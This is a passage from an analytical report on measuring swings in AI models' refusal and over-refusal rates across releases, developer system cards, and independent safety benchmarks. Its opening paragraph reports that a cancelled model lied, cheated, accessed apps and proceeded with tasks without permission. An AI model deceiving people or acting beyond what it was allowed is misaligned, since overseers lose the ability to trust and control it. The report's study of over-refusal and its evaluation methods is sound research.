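A public series also leaves out models that developers decide not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 after planning to launch it in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and tended to press ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). These problems were not about refusals.

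If developers also hold back models that refuse far too much or too little, the published swings could shrink without any improvement in training. Suppose a developer's new models miss its target refusal rate by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, so two successive releases can differ by as much as 40 points. If the developer starts withholding any model that misses by more than 10 points, the largest possible difference falls to 20. Users would be better off, but only because the developer screened its models more strictly. Outsiders could tell whether screening or training had reduced the swings only if developers published results for the models they withheld.

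### A protocol for a comparable series

1. Choose between testing bare models and testing services, and keep the system prompt and settings the same. Record the date, the exact model name and any error codes.
2. Fix the harmless and harmful prompts before testing, and keep some similar prompts private to check for leaks. If the lists change, compare models only on the prompts they share.
3. Test every release soon after it comes out, save the full responses, and mark any missing releases as gaps.
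4. Retest a saved copy of one open model in every round. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, the test has changed.
5. Use a judge that can also be saved, with separate labels for refusals, harmless replies and substantive help. Have people check a sample from each new release.
6. Before changing the judge, have the old and new judges label the same stored responses, and run the old one twice to see how often it contradicts itself. Zhang and Yang's check takes about 200 calls to a judge, but a refusal series needs about 200 responses from each model line, because a shift in one line can disappear in the average. That is enough to reveal a 6-point shift, though not a 2-point one. If the new judge passes, rejudge the whole archive.
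7. Count a reversal as a swing only if it appears with two different judges and is clearly larger than any change in the open model from step 4.

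## Can models built to different refusal policies be compared?

Researchers can compare models built to different refusal policies, but they first have to decide whose rules define a mistake. If they use a fixed outside standard, a developer that changes its policy seems to have made an error or corrected one, even though the change is not an error under the developer's own current policy. Swings can therefore appear to shrink by one measure but not the other. Testers can avoid the problem by using only requests that every policy treats alike, but that leaves out many of the subjects on which refusals have changed most.

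### One request under two policies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which strategies work best for car thieves. OpenAI's earlier policy told models to refuse prompts that sought or too closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the revised policy, which allows a broad overview of commonly known methods.

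A benchmark has to list this question as either harmful or harmless. If the question is listed as harmful, the older model's refusal is correct and the newer model's overview may count as harmful compliance. If it is listed as harmless, the older model's refusal counts as over-refusal. Either way, the benchmark records an error by a model that did what its developer intended. If OpenAI later banned such overviews again, the benchmark would also record a swing.

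Scale AI expects definitions of harm to differ between companies, so its leaderboard scores every model against Scale AI's own fixed definition. The alternative is to score each model against the policy its developer had when the model came out.

In this invented example, the outside standard calls for refusing 50 of 100 borderline requests, while the developer keeps changing how many it wants refused:

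| Release | Developer's target | Requests refused | Distance from outside standard | Distance from policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | +30 | +20 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 | +30 | +5 |
| 4 | 42 | 40 | −10 | −2 |

The changes are −40, +40 and −40 when measured against the outside standard, so the swings persist. They are −30, +15 and −7 when measured against the developer's policy, so the swings shrink. The reverse can also happen. If the four models refused 80, 40, 60 and 50 requests and the policy's targets were 60, 60, 40 and 70, the changes would shrink from 40 to 20 to 10 against the outside standard but stay at 40 against the policy.

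The outside standard is the better guide to what users experience, because their needs don't change when a developer revises its policy. Distance from policy shows whether the developer is getting better at building the model it wants. A developer could match its policy closely and still be undecided about what it wants, as in the table.

Neither measure can show why a developer changed its policy, since new evidence of risk, user complaints or a new law could all lead to the same change. Matching totals can also mislead. If a policy calls for 60 refusals, a model could refuse 60 requests but not the right ones, so testers should check each response against the policy.

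### How safe completions work

In August 2025, OpenAI changed its policy and training method with GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces the change with a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework. The user might be preparing a display, doing a school project or building a bomb. Under the old method, the model judged the request and either answered in full or refused.

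This made the wording of a request very important. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion (general guidance without operational details) and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts and receives a reward for each response:

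reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours guidance over a bare refusal even when both withhold the same information. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' finding that default refusals nearly disappeared in GPT-5.

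The test under the revised policy is whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

### Did it work?

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe responses more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with unclear intent) and 10 points on malicious ones.

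Those two models differ in many ways, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Safe responses to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of bare refusals.

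The automated grader in these tests applied OpenAI's own policy, so the safety scores measure how closely responses followed that policy. OpenAI also had people judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's response more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time, with the rest ties. GPT-5 therefore did better than o3 by both OpenAI's policy and the raters' own judgment, though OpenAI designed and ran both tests.

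The unsafe responses also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Why a refuse-or-answer label misreads the result

GPT-5's response to the pyrotechnics question opens with an apology and declines to give currents or battery types. It then points to fire-safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A keyword rule would label this a refusal, while a judge that counts any attempt to help would label it an answer. Neither label shows that the response withheld technical details but offered other help.

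The choice of judge could determine whether GPT-5 appears stricter or looser than o3. Because o3 fully answered the engineering version of the question, a keyword rule would count GPT-5's apology as a tightening. If GPT-5 gave the same partial help on the suspicious version, which o3 refused, the more generous judge would count that as a loosening.

Scoring helpfulness and harm separately avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues graded safe responses from 1 (no value) to 4 (fully addresses the request), and graded unsafe ones by how severe and how likely the harm was. A tester looking for swings could track helpfulness scores on harmless requests and harm scores on harmful ones. But the helpfulness average excludes unsafe responses, so two models' averages may cover different prompts.

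Other developers and researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer the more helpful of the responses its policy allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for including explanations and constructive alternatives in refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. A judge that relied on phrasing could mistake a model modified this way for a more lenient one.

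### What developers' own tests add

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards since Claude Opus 4 have covered both harmful and harmless requests, with harm defined by the company's usage policy. These cards are the closest available source to a long series of measurements of how far models depart from their developer's policy.

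An early comparison showed a tightening. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model handled without helping, of 97.27% for Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. Later comparisons went the other way. In this table, each row comes from a single card, so both of its models took the same test:

| Card | Models compared | Harmful requests helped with | Harmless requests refused |
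|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 0.7% → 2.2% | 0.71% → 0.06% |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | 2.5% → 3.1% | 0.35% → 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 3.1% → 5.3% | 0.01% → 0% |

Over-refusal fell and harmful compliance rose at all three steps, so these comparisons contain no swing. The first two steps are also between models from different tiers of Anthropic's range. The table ends with the model before the current Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade.

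Fable 5.1 was more lenient than Fable 5 without a system prompt, but the change looks different in Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. In that version, which is the one most users see, each model helped with about 0.5% of harmful requests, while over-refusal fell from 0.59% to 0.34%.

### When the developer changes the test

Combining figures from different cards is risky. Across Opus 4, 4.1, 4.6, 4.8 and 5, the reported shares of harmful requests the model helped with are 2.7%, 1.2%, 0.7%, 2.5% and 3.7%, which appear to show a fall followed by a larger rise. But in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic judged that model comparable to Opus 4.8, so the increase from 2.5% to 3.7% may come from changes to the test.

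Anthropic says that scores for older models vary between cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. Fable 5's over-refusal rate in the app was 0.49% in the June card and 0.59% in the September card. That difference of 0.10 percentage points is two fifths as large as the improvement credited to Fable 5.1.

The April update added a category for illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the requests in this category, while Opus 4.6 failed under 5%. That difference accounted for almost all of the gap in harmful compliance that Anthropic measured between the two models.

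Responses about drugs also account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and the policy on drugs is debatable. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively and flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A developer that favoured harm reduction might have counted those responses as correct.

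OpenAI's series has a clearer break. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer gave a useful signal. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results and introduced a new set of longer conversations modelled on real use. The new set is harder by design, so lower scores on it are not evidence that refusals have loosened.

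On the harder set, GPT-5's main chat model did significantly better than GPT-4o on illicit requests but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual-exploitation failures low severity. The metric counts only unsafe responses, so it does not measure over-refusal.

OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. So even the baseline in a developer's series can change.

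### Why they cannot replace independent tests

Developers know what they wanted the model to refuse, and they can test it before release, with and without its system prompt or filters. They can also run far more prompts than most outsiders can afford. Anthropic's tests, for example, cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the margins of error on its over-refusal rates are mostly below a tenth of a percentage point. Independent test series rarely have any of these advantages.

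But the developer also writes the policy, chooses the prompts, grades the responses and decides when to change the test. An over-refusal rate of 0% can't improve, and it may be a poor guide to how a model handles harder requests. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the over-refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards fell from 0.71% to 0.35%, while refusals of *RefusalBench*'s benign protein-design prompts rose from 33% to 57%. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's tests cover many subjects and leave out the extra safeguards it uses in production. But a biologist who relied only on Anthropic's figures would have wrongly expected fewer refusals from the newer model.

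Comparisons between companies are even weaker. If Anthropic reports 5% harmful compliance and OpenAI reports 3%, the gap could come from differences in their prompts, grading or refusal policies.

### Three ways to score across policies

One option is to score only requests on which all the policies agree. Any failure is a mistake by every developer's rules, and policy changes can't create false swings. This would remove many of SORRY-Bench's prompts, since nearly half of its categories cover potentially inappropriate topics or professional advice. However, the remaining requests may be too easy. Kaiyom and colleagues included SimpleSafetyTests in HELM Safety as a rough lower bound because it covers obviously or universally harmful requests. Stanford's AIMS lab now marks that test as saturated.

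Reporting results by category keeps more of the prompts and shows where a change happened. GPT-5's improvement on illicit requests and decline on threatening hate speech would partly cancel out in an average. But categories are often too broad to isolate a change in policy. An overview of car theft and instructions for stealing a particular car belong to the same category, and OpenAI's revised policy allows only the first. Each category also has fewer prompts than the full set, so its margin of error is larger.

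The most informative option is to score the same saved responses against several policies, such as an outside standard, the policy in force at release and the developer's newest one. Swings that appear under every policy are unlikely to come from a policy change. If they appear only under the outside standard, the developer probably changed its policy between releases and trained each model to match.

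Comparing models built to different refusal policies requires public policies that judges can apply consistently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) chose OpenAI's Model Spec because it was then the only detailed public specification. They gave the full document to three leading models and asked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. Each prompt forced a choice between two values. For example, one prompt asked for an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

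Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.42. On the prompts where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, a majority of the judges found fault with all five models 9.7% of the time, but counting any single judge's objection raised the figure to 49.4%. These prompts were unusually difficult, but they resemble the cases on which policies differ, so a measure of distance from policy could swing depending on how a judge reads the policy.

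### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis chose the first option for its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index starts with harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. Industry partners helped choose these harms, and the firm developed an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft.

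The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks can get around refusals.

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts for *FORTRESS*. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the response, which can capture partial help better than a single label. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* lists three domains: chemical, biological and other weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activity. The benchmark also includes a set of benign prompts.

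Each model's score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are so serious. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by refusing everything on a dangerous subject.

That weighting suits a buyer choosing a model, but it can hide a swing. Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers (a ratio chosen only for illustration) and three successive models get these results:

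| Release | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 80% | 90 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 88% | 94% | 90 | +0.19 |

The combined score stays the same, although over-refusal rises from 10% to 20% and then falls to 6%. Anyone comparing successive models on the leaderboard should therefore compare the two parts separately. The two parts also provide the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate d′ and c.

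Testing many models with one set of prompts removes a major source of drift, but the launch results don't show how each model behaved when it came out. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so an older model's score may reflect filters added after its release. It runs open models itself, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Comparing an open model with a proprietary one therefore mixes differences in training with differences in safeguards.

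Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks to its test set. To keep results comparable across generations, it would have to continue reporting results on the original set or rerun the older models on the new one.

### What is lost without the disputed requests

Artificial Analysis leaves out manipulation, bias, ideological preference and other subjects where people can reasonably disagree about how a model should respond. It also leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. Several of the largest changes in refusals have been on these subjects. Kowal and colleagues recorded them in Gemini on persuasion, SpeechMap in Grok on contentious speech, and OR-Bench in GPT-4o on privacy.

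Those changes might not affect the Safety Index. Developers have little reason to reconsider whether a model should help with a chemical weapon, but they can reasonably disagree, and change their minds, about erotica for adults or a one-sided political post. A test limited to universally condemned harms could therefore show steady refusals even if the same models swung widely on everything else.

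The loss also affects measurements of over-refusal. A harmless request about a notorious danger, such as how nerve agents work in general terms, is easier to agree on than one about how to persuade a relative to change their vote. If testers keep only the first kind, they will miss users' complaints about refusals of the second.

Testers could keep the disputed requests and report them as a separate series, marked with the date of every known policy change. Readers could then see whether a reversal on sexual content, for example, followed a published policy change. If the developer had published nothing, readers could not tell whether the reversal was intended.
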